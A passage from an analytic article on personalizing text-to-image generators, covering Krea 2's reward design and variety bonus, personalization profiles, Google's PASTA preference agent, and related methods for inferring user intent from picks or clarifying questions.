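Krea argued at the time that pooling many people's judgments works for qualities with a right answer, such as anatomy, legible text and following the prompt. For aesthetics, it considered pooling almost counterproductive. If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both sets of choices will favor neither style strongly enough to please anyone.

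Whether pooled choices favor a compromise depends on how much people value styles other than their favorite. Suppose styles lie along a line, with one group's favorite at −1 and an equally large group's favorite at +1. If a style's value to a person is minus the square of its distance from their favorite, the style at 0 is worth −1 to everybody, while each group's favorite is worth 0 to that group and −4 to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the middle style then beats either favorite in 61% of pooled picks, even though it is nobody's first choice. But if people value their favorite at 2 and every other style at 0, the middle style wins only 31% of the time.

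So Krea's argument holds when both groups would accept some inoffensive style. A clean, glossy image might be acceptable to fans of both fashion photographs and minimalist drawings, even though it is hard to picture a midpoint between the two.

Krea also blamed the tools that developers use to select training data. It found that a popular aesthetic scoring model favored bright images and images with women, blurry backgrounds or soft textures. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that public preference datasets also introduced symmetrical, bland compositions, and that Krea got better results from fewer than a million carefully chosen images.

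An opinionated model does not necessarily produce more variety across users, since everyone still starts from the same default. Although Krea distrusts pooled taste, Black Forest Labs supported the release with human preference tests, in which the model beat earlier open models and matched some closed ones. Those tests show that many people liked the new style, but not that it suited people with different tastes.

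### How Krea trained Krea 2

Krea changed direction with Krea 2, the first generator it built from scratch, which it intended to render almost any style. In *Introducing Krea 2*, Krea (2026) says it now wants AI to be an "unopinionated" medium.

In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe how they tried to keep that range. They did not select the early training images for beauty, because scoring models can score deliberate blur as a flaw. At higher resolutions they used such scores only to remove extremely poor images. They also excluded AI-generated pictures from this first stage because they found that even a small share biased the model's output. This keeps other generators' house styles from entering through the web images, which is one way retraining could make generators more alike.

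The researchers trained the model for taste at a later stage. They fine-tuned it on a small, hand-picked set of highly attractive images, then trained it on preference pairs with their own variant of DPO. They generated the first pairs automatically. For the final adjustment, they used only human judgments, from in-house annotators who knew the model's weaknesses.

These annotators can notice a recurring defect that a casual user would miss, and they probably apply more consistent standards. But they didn't write the customers' requests, so they know no more about what each customer wanted than Midjourney's raters do. Krea has replaced the taste of a crowd with that of a smaller group, and the report does not give the group's size or any measure of how much its members agree.

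The last stage was reinforcement learning with four separate rewards:

- **Aesthetics.** A Bradley–Terry reward model scores how attractive each image looks. This is the main reward.
- **Prompt-following.** A judge checks the image against a list of requirements taken from the prompt. For "a tiger beside three red flowers", the list might ask whether there is a tiger, whether there are three flowers and whether they are red.
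- **Text.** This reward covers whether words in the image are correct.
- **Structure.** A dedicated model looks for extra fingers, malformed limbs and similar errors. Lee and colleagues added it because training on aesthetics and prompt-following alone produced images that looked plausible only at first glance.

PickScore combines appeal and fit with the prompt in one score learned from the same picks. Krea's separate rewards can show that an image is beautiful but has only two of the three flowers requested. The generator may still favor that image over a plainer one with all three, depending on how the rewards are weighted, and the report doesn't give the weights. The checklist also covers only what the user wrote down.

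### A bonus for variety

Krea 2 also includes a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description before image generation begins. It might add a setting, a camera angle and lighting to "jaguar", so it determines many details the user left open.

Lee and colleagues first trained the expander to reconstruct long captions from short, casual versions of them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward expansions that led to good images and stayed faithful to the request. This training can make an expander use one safe style that scores well for everything. To prevent that, they added a reward for visual differences among the images made from one prompt. When they gradually reduced this reward during training, variety collapsed once its weight became too small, so they had to keep it active throughout.

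A simplified calculation shows why a small bonus might fail completely instead of helping a little. Suppose the expander can write in a house style or one alternative, and the house style earns 1 extra point for quality. Each expansion also earns a bonus of $\lambda$ times the share of the group in the other style. If a share $q$ uses the house style, the two options earn equal rewards when

$$1 + \lambda(1-q) = \lambda q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

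At $\lambda = 4$, training settles with 62.5% of expansions in the house style, and at $\lambda = 2$ with 75%. At $\lambda = 1$ or below, all expansions end up in the house style, because even a lone expansion in the other style gets too little added reward to offset its lower quality score.

Krea's finding is useful evidence from a commercial developer that rewarding image quality can reduce variety, but the report gives no measurements of the collapse. The expander was learning from reward models at this stage, so the finding does not show what training directly on users' picks would do.

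The added variety may not match what users had in mind. If someone types "jaguar" and wants the animal, an expander that offers the animal, a car and a jaguar-print sofa adds variety but leaves fewer useful images in the grid. In the DALL-E experiment by Jahani and colleagues, automatic prompt rewriting made it harder for people to reproduce a particular picture. Krea's faithfulness checks should catch expansions that contradict the prompt, but not those that contradict what the user wanted but didn't write.

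### Ratings in advance or controls for each image

Krea 2 lets users steer the style with reference images. According to Krea, users can combine several references, set the strength of each, and choose how much the images in a batch vary. Someone designing a poster can upload a grainy photograph and ask for that look without describing it.

A reference chosen for the poster is better evidence of what the user wants than a profile made from hundreds of unrelated comparisons. Using a reference also takes more effort, since the user has to know roughly what they want and find an example. A profile works automatically after the initial ratings, which suits someone who wants their usual taste applied to a quick sketch.

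In practice, the two products overlap. Midjourney's moodboards resemble Krea's style references, and Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes* (2026) lists a December launch of Krea Bots, AI assistants that store a team's preferences. The products differ more clearly when a user gives no guidance. Midjourney then falls back on its community's preferences, while Krea relies on a model tuned by its own staff and an expander trained to vary the results.

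Krea's newest technical report covers Krea 3, which Krea describes as a model for fast, inexpensive image editing. The default style probably matters less in editing, because the user's picture already has a style.

### Learning one person's taste from their images

Neither company has shown in these publications how well it can predict an individual's taste. In *ImageGem*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied the question with public data from Civitai, where people share images and small add-ons, called LoRAs, that change a generator's style or subject. The dataset covers about 57,000 users, 242,000 LoRAs and 4.9 million images.

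In one test, the researchers hid each user's most recent image and tried to find it among about a million, using the user's earlier images. Their best method placed it in the top 100 for 24% of users, compared with about 0.01% for random guessing. Past images clearly help predict the next one, but much of this could be because users were still working on the same project. Someone who has just made 20 pictures of a dragon will probably make another.

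The choice of LoRA may reveal more about lasting preferences. For 18% of users, the best method ranked the next LoRA they chose in its top 10 out of 53,590. But popular LoRAs are easier to predict for everyone, so this figure reflects both individual taste and general popularity.

Guo, Xie and colleagues then tried to adapt generators to individuals. They represented each LoRA as a list of numbers $\theta$ and looked for a direction $v$ that separated LoRAs a user would like from those the user would not. Moving along it gives a personalized version:

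$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ plays a role similar to Midjourney's stylize setting. The paper demonstrates model editing for three users, and CLIP and another AI model judged that the edited models' images looked more like each user's earlier work. The preference labels also came from AI models. One described a typical group of the user's images, and CLIP labeled LoRAs as preferred if their examples matched the description. Nobody asked the three users whether they preferred the new images, so the evidence that they would is indirect.

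The same paper reports that training on its data improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than training on Pick-a-Pic did. That result is weak evidence about user feedback, because the researchers chose the preferred and rejected images by their HPSv2 scores. Bai and colleagues' study of Pick-a-Pic is better evidence of individual taste, because it predicted people's actual choices.

### Does a profile narrow what its own user sees?

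The answer depends partly on what the user already likes. Midjourney doesn't explain in its announcements how a profile acts on the generator, but a simple model is to multiply the default probability of each image by a factor for the user's taste:

$$p_u(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\,e^{s\,t_u(x)}$$

Here $t_u(x)$ is how much user $u$ likes image $x$, and $s$ is the strength of the profile. Suppose the default generator makes glossy images 80% of the time and muted ones 20% of the time. Ana prefers muted images by 2 points, and Ben prefers glossy ones by the same amount. The last three columns give the chance that two images differ in style:

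| Strength $s$ | Muted images for Ana | Muted images for Ben | Two of Ana's differ | Two of Ben's differ | One of each differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no profile) | 20% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 65% | 3% | 46% | 6% | 64% |
| 2 | 93% | 0.5% | 13% | 1% | 93% |

At moderate strength, Ana sees more variety than before, because her profile offsets a default that rarely gave her what she liked. Ben already liked the default, so his profile only removes exceptions to it. At high strength, both see much less variety than they would without a profile. Midjourney's advice to test version 8 at the maximum setting may therefore have narrowed what many users saw, although the company also told them to treat that version as experimental.

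The way a system summarizes someone's taste can narrow the results further. Guo, Xie and colleagues described each user with the nine images closest to the center of one representative cluster. For someone who makes both watercolor landscapes and robot designs, this method could leave out one interest. Separate profiles avoid the problem if the user thinks to create them.

Ratings can also reinforce a profile. If Ana rates only images that her profile helped to make, she will rarely see a glossy picture that might change her mind. Midjourney's ranking pages partly counter this by showing images from outside a user's own work. The swimsuit pictures that kept annoying Gwern may have had this benefit, though a system could check for changes in taste without showing such pictures every few pairs.

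Ana's and Ben's profiles make their images differ more from each other, but shared codes could make images more alike if thousands of people use them to borrow one admired profile, even though each person has chosen to leave the default. To measure both effects, researchers could run the same prompts with each user's own profile, a popular borrowed profile and no profile, at several stylize settings, and compare the variety within and between accounts. They would also need to ask users which sets they found most useful, since Ben may be happy without the muted pictures.

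## PASTA: inferring intent from a series of choices

A personalization profile can be a poor guide when someone who usually likes muted landscapes needs a loud poster for a school fair. The Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-image Agent (PASTA) starts each session with only a prompt and uses the user's picks over several turns to work out what they want this time. Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues developed it at Google and first posted their paper, *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), in December 2024. PASTA rewrites prompts and leaves the image generator unchanged, so a pick affects only what that user sees next.

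### One session, turn by turn

The user types an opening prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both text and images, then writes 25 versions of it, called *prompt expansions*, in five categories. For "A train is going down the train tracks", the categories were lighting, type of train, surroundings, artistic style and complete rephrasings.

A second model, the selector, chooses four of the 25, with at most one from each category. Stable Diffusion XL makes four images from each, and the user sees 16 images in four columns, without the prompts behind them. The user picks a column, Gemini writes 25 new expansions based on the session so far, and the next turn begins. In the train example, a simulated user picked the column for "Railroad journey, scenic view", and the next expansions included tracks through a sunlit valley and a train disappearing into a mountain tunnel. A session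 lasts five turns, or 80 images.

The selector works only with text. If someone picks a column because one picture happened to include a dog that no prompt mentioned, the selector has no information about the dog. Gemini does receive the images, so it could still add a dog to the next expansions.

### Raters with goals of their own

About 100 paid raters completed more than 7,000 sessions, in which the system chose the four expansions at random. The raters wrote their own prompts of up to 12 words, with a specific image in mind. Nabati and colleagues told them to pick the column containing the best single image, judged by its general quality and how well it matched their original intent.

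The raters therefore knew what the prompt was supposed to mean, unlike the annotators behind HPSv3. But there was no target picture, so nobody else can check how close a session came to what the rater had in mind. The raters may also have been easier to satisfy because they had no use for the images. Because the instructions discouraged generic prompts such as "a temple", the data probably contains few prompts as ambiguous as "jaguar".

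After the fifth turn, raters went back and scored every column from 1 to 5 for satisfaction. These scores show whether a rater chose among four good columns or picked the least bad one. But the final images may have influenced how raters scored the earlier ones.

### User types and simulated users

To train the selector, Nabati and colleagues needed more sessions than they could pay for, so they built a model of how users choose. It assumes that every user belongs to one of several hidden types. For a user of type $k$, the probability of picking column $\ell$ is

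$$P(\ell \mid k) = \frac{e^{\tau R_{k,\ell}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{\tau R_{k,j}}}$$

where $R_{k,\ell}$ is how much that type values the column and $\tau$ controls how consistently people pick the column they value most. This is the Luce choice rule with a separate set of values for each type.

The model learns the types from people's choices rather than starting with predefined ones. Training alternates between two steps. The first uses each person's recorded choices to estimate how likely that person is to belong to each type. The second adjusts each type's values to fit the choices of its likely members. The researchers first trained the model on Pick-a-Pic and two other public datasets, then fine-tuned it on their raters' sessions. Its accuracy improved as they added types, up to about 16, and reached roughly 70% on the raters' choices.

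Some of the types favored animals, food or a particular style. These are tastes rather than intentions. So although the model takes the opening prompt into account, in each session PASTA is partly inferring preferences that a long-term profile would store.

The researchers then used the model to simulate users. For each session, they drew a user type and an opening prompt at random and had the model pick the columns, which gave them more than 30,000 further sessions.

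### Updating between two readings

A simpler example, with made-up values, shows how picks can reveal what a user means by a prompt. Someone types "a picture of cricket", which could mean the insect or the game, and the system starts by treating the two as equally likely. It shows two columns for each meaning. A column has a value of 2 if it matches what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. Under the Luce rule, a user who wants the insect then picks an insect column 88% of the time, while a user who wants the game picks an insect column 12% of the time.

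Suppose the user picks an insect column. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{insect} \mid \text{pick}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

If the next turn also offers two of each and the user picks the insect again, the probability rises to 98%. If they pick the game instead, it returns to 50%.

The calculation can also allow for aesthetic appeal. Suppose the game pictures are more attractive, which adds 1 to their value for everybody. Picking an insect column then raises the probability of the insect to 94%, while picking a game column raises the probability of the game to only 78%. Choosing the less attractive images is therefore stronger evidence of intent. To make this correction, a system needs a separate estimate of how attractive each image is to people who didn't ask for it.

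### Showing candidates that differ in meaning

What the system can learn from a pick depends on what it shows. With the original values, these are the chances that its best guess about the user's meaning is right after one pick:

| Columns shown | Best guess is right |
|---|---|
| Two insect, two game | 88% |
| Three insect, one game | 83% |
| Four insect | 50% |

If all four options are polished pictures of insects, users who wanted the game choose the same way as users who wanted the insect, so the pick doesn't reveal which they meant. The system might still learn that the user likes close-ups, but it might also wrongly infer from the pick that the user wants an insect. Including even one column of pictures of the game avoids most of this problem.

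Nabati and colleagues define a similar idea for user types, calling a candidate set *identifying* for two types if they would make different choices when shown it or be satisfied to different degrees. Training data is enough to tell all the types apart if, for every pair of types, it includes an identifying set that both could have seen. They used random selection partly to make such sets likely.

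An earlier paper, *PrefGen* (2023), chose pairs of images on the same principle. It assumes that a user has an ideal combination of visual attributes and prefers whichever image is closer to it. Each choice rules out the combinations closer to the rejected image, and a well-chosen pair lets one choice rule out many of them.

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, choose one feature at a time. Their system, APE, asks a multiple-choice question such as which lighting the user wants, and illustrates each answer with a picture. It selects the feature $v$ with the highest value of

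$$\alpha_v \left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the user wants option $i$ and $\alpha_v$ is how much the feature matters to the result. The sum measures information in the same way as the formula for Gwern's rankings, so APE favors questions that are both important and hard to guess. It makes all the pictures for a question from the same seed, so they should differ mainly in the feature it asks about. That goes some way toward solving the problem he had with mismatched pairs.

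In tests with simulated users, asking questions helped more than using the formula to choose them. On a set of professional design tasks, similarity to the target image was 0.471 with the original prompt. It rose to 0.596 when a language model chose the questions without the formula, and to 0.613 when it used the formula.

### How PASTA chooses what to show

PASTA's selector doesn't calculate probabilities for different readings. It learns from recorded sessions which expansions tend to lead to a satisfied user at the end. For a history $h$ and an expansion $p$, it estimates a value $f(h, p)$, and the value of a set $P$ of four expansions is their average:

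$$q(h, P) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{p \in P} f(h, p)$$

This saves a lot of computation because the selector scores only 25 expansions, not all 3,125 ways to take four from different categories. It then takes the best expansion from each of the four strongest categories.

Training uses implicit Q-learning, which compares the estimated value of the set the user saw with the estimated value of the situation that followed after each turn. The second estimate leans toward the better results in the data because underestimates are weighted by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3. The selector can therefore learn to do better than the random choices in its data without guessing how users would have reacted to sets they never saw.

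The reward comes only after the last turn, so two unwanted columns in the first turn don't lower it if they lead to better images later. A commercial product might have to be more cautious, since a real user can leave after the first turn.

However, averaging separate scores doesn't account for contrast, which is the advantage of showing an insect beside a cricket match. PASTA relies on its category rule for contrast, but the rule doesn't guarantee a variety of meanings. For "cricket", it would allow an insect at sunset, an insect on a leaf, a watercolor insect and a green insect.

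### Results with people and with simulated users

Nabati and colleagues trained three versions of PASTA and compared them with Gemini 1.5 Flash without this training. Raters judged whether each turn's images were better than, worse than or about the same as the previous turn's. A separate test used simulated users instead of people, and the table gives their average score when only the final turn counted.

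| Training data | Raters, compared with untrained Gemini | Score from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Human sessions | Better | 8.70 |
| Simulated sessions | Slightly worse | 9.26 |
| Both | Best of all | 8.81 |

The version trained only on simulated sessions did best with simulated users and worst with real ones. Its training had fitted it to the user model, which differs from real people in important ways. For example, simulated users choose purely by preference, unaffected by a column's position or by earlier turns. Simulated data was still useful alongside human data, perhaps because the real sessions corrected some of these errors.

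Even the version trained on human sessions depended on the user model. Nabati and colleagues used the model to identify each rater's most likely type, then used that type's values as the reward. They also report that the model's scores for real sessions rose from turn to turn, but the agent had trained on rewards from the same model, so this is much weaker evidence than the raters' own judgments.

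Those judgments have limitations too. An agent can improve from turn to turn because it started badly. The researchers couldn't assign raters to the different versions at random, so differences between groups of raters may have affected the results. A direct comparison of final images avoids the first problem, and there PASTA achieved an "85% relative improvement" over untrained Gemini. The improvement was 20% when the image generator was Flux, which PASTA had not trained with.

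Google's own summary of these results, *A collaborative approach to image generation* (Tennenholtz and Boutilier, 2025), reports instead that 85% of raters preferred PASTA's final images. If a relative improvement of 85% means that PASTA won 1.85 times as often as Gemini, with no ties, it won only about 65% of comparisons. The summary also reports that training on human data alone did not beat the baseline. PASTA trained on both kinds of data probably makes better final images, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

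It is also unclear whether PASTA makes different people's images less alike. Starting from "An image of happiness", it produced visibly different pictures for different simulated user types, but nobody measured how much real users' final images varied. Within a session, the images are supposed to become more alike as the agent learns what the user wants.

### Likes and dislikes, one feature at a time

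Two methods from 2026 do not train an agent. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) introduced APPO, in which a user selects any number of images in each round. A language model keeps the prompts behind the selected images, rewrites the rejected prompts to be more like the ones it kept, and creates new variations. If the rewritten prompts become too similar to the kept ones, the method makes larger changes when creating variations.

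This can go wrong when a user likes one image for its composition and another for its colors, because the language model has to guess which feature of each image the user liked. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called hierarchical relevance feedback that separates the features instead. Users mark each image as liked or disliked, and an AI model labels the image's features from a fixed list. The method settles broad qualities such as artistic style first, then composition and color, and finally details such as texture.

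For each possible value of a feature, such as "watercolor" for style, it calculates an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{A \cdot D}{B \cdot C}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the numbers of liked and disliked watercolors, and $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of liked and disliked images in other styles. Suppose a user sees four watercolors and four other images, and likes three of the watercolors and one of the others. The odds ratio is then 9. To avoid extreme results from little data, the method starts every count at 1, which reduces the ratio to 4. Styles with higher ratios are more likely to appear in the next round.

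Each round's counts also have a weight, which is highest when half the images are watercolors and zero when all or none are. This is the "cricket" problem again, since a round of nothing but watercolors can't show whether the user likes watercolor.

Fifteen people each used the method to recreate ten target images. They needed 11.2 rounds on average, compared with 13.9 for APPO, and their images were closer to the targets. Without the weights, the average rose to 12.9 rounds, and without the hierarchy it rose to 14.6. In a second test, the same people followed their own taste and again needed fewer rounds than with APPO.

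Both methods rely on the opening prompt to make the subject clear. They would help someone who wants a moody watercolor of an insect, but they aren't designed to find out whether "cricket" means an insect. Hierarchical feedback also uses a fixed list of features, so it can't learn about an unusual quality that its developers left out.

### Picking or asking

A system could instead ask the user what "cricket" means. In *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that either asks a clarifying question or offers written descriptions of the possible scenes. The language models they tested were better at writing questions than at listing the possible scenes.

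M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the expected improvement in the final result:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the answer, and $U(y)$ the value of result $y$ to the user. The same formula can put a value on a pick. If the right kind of cricket is worth 1 and the wrong kind 0, guessing at once has an expected value of 0.5. A pick from two insect and two game columns raises that to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. Asking "The insect or the game?" raises it to 1, a gain of 0.5, if the user answers correctly, and takes less time than looking through 16 pictures.

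Questions suit meaning, but they work less well for appearance, which users often can't put into words. Someone may recognize the right light for a portrait without being able to describe it, so showing them pictures is a better way to find out what they want.

M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask better questions. They hid details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. With one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. When neither version could ask questions, both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from the questions. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model also helped users get closer to a photograph they had been given, with fewer questions and in less time.

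An assigned photograph makes the result easy to measure, but it also specifies every detail, whereas a person imagining a family breakfast may have no idea what wood the table is made of.

None of these studies compares picking images with answering text questions on the same task. The closest comparisons are with writing. In Li and colleagues' study, people using APPO needed fewer rounds and reported less mental effort than people who edited prompts or wrote feedback. Wen and colleagues had 128 people pursue their own ideas for a logo, a room or a similar design. Those who used APE rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher than those who wrote prompts by hand. APE shows pictures together with a question and labels, so we can't tell which part helped.

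### Effort and changing goals

Clicking is easier than writing, and raters left a written comment in only about 20% of PASTA's sessions, although they could add one at every turn. But a series of picks still takes work. APE's users generated images 4.9 times on average, compared with 8.1 for those who wrote prompts, but they also answered about ten picture questions each, which that count leaves out. The two groups reported similar workloads. The number of questions can also understate the work, because questions differ in length. In M R and colleagues' simulations, the trained model's questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's.

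A harder problem is that people may change their minds when they see the options. One of APE's users hadn't thought about lighting until asked about it, and then discovered a preference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people refine their goals as they see results, yet their method treats a changed goal as a new task. Wang and colleagues told participants to keep their preferences stable, and PASTA's raters had to judge every turn by their original intent. These instructions make the experiments easier to interpret, but they exclude changes of mind, which probably happen often in ordinary use.

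The updating rule also handles a change of mind poorly. Suppose a user picks the insect three times, then decides that the game would be better and picks the game in the last two turns. The later picks cancel two of the earlier ones, and the system ends the session assigning an 88% probability to the user wanting the insect. It could give recent picks more weight, but then a single careless click would have more influence.

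Satisfaction at the end of a session can't show whether the user discovered a better idea or settled for what the system kept offering. Before the session, researchers could ask users to describe the image they want, and afterward ask them to explain any differences between that description and the final image. They could also start some users with different sets of images. If users with similar descriptions ended up with the kind of image their first set favored, the system would be shaping their goals as well as inferring them.
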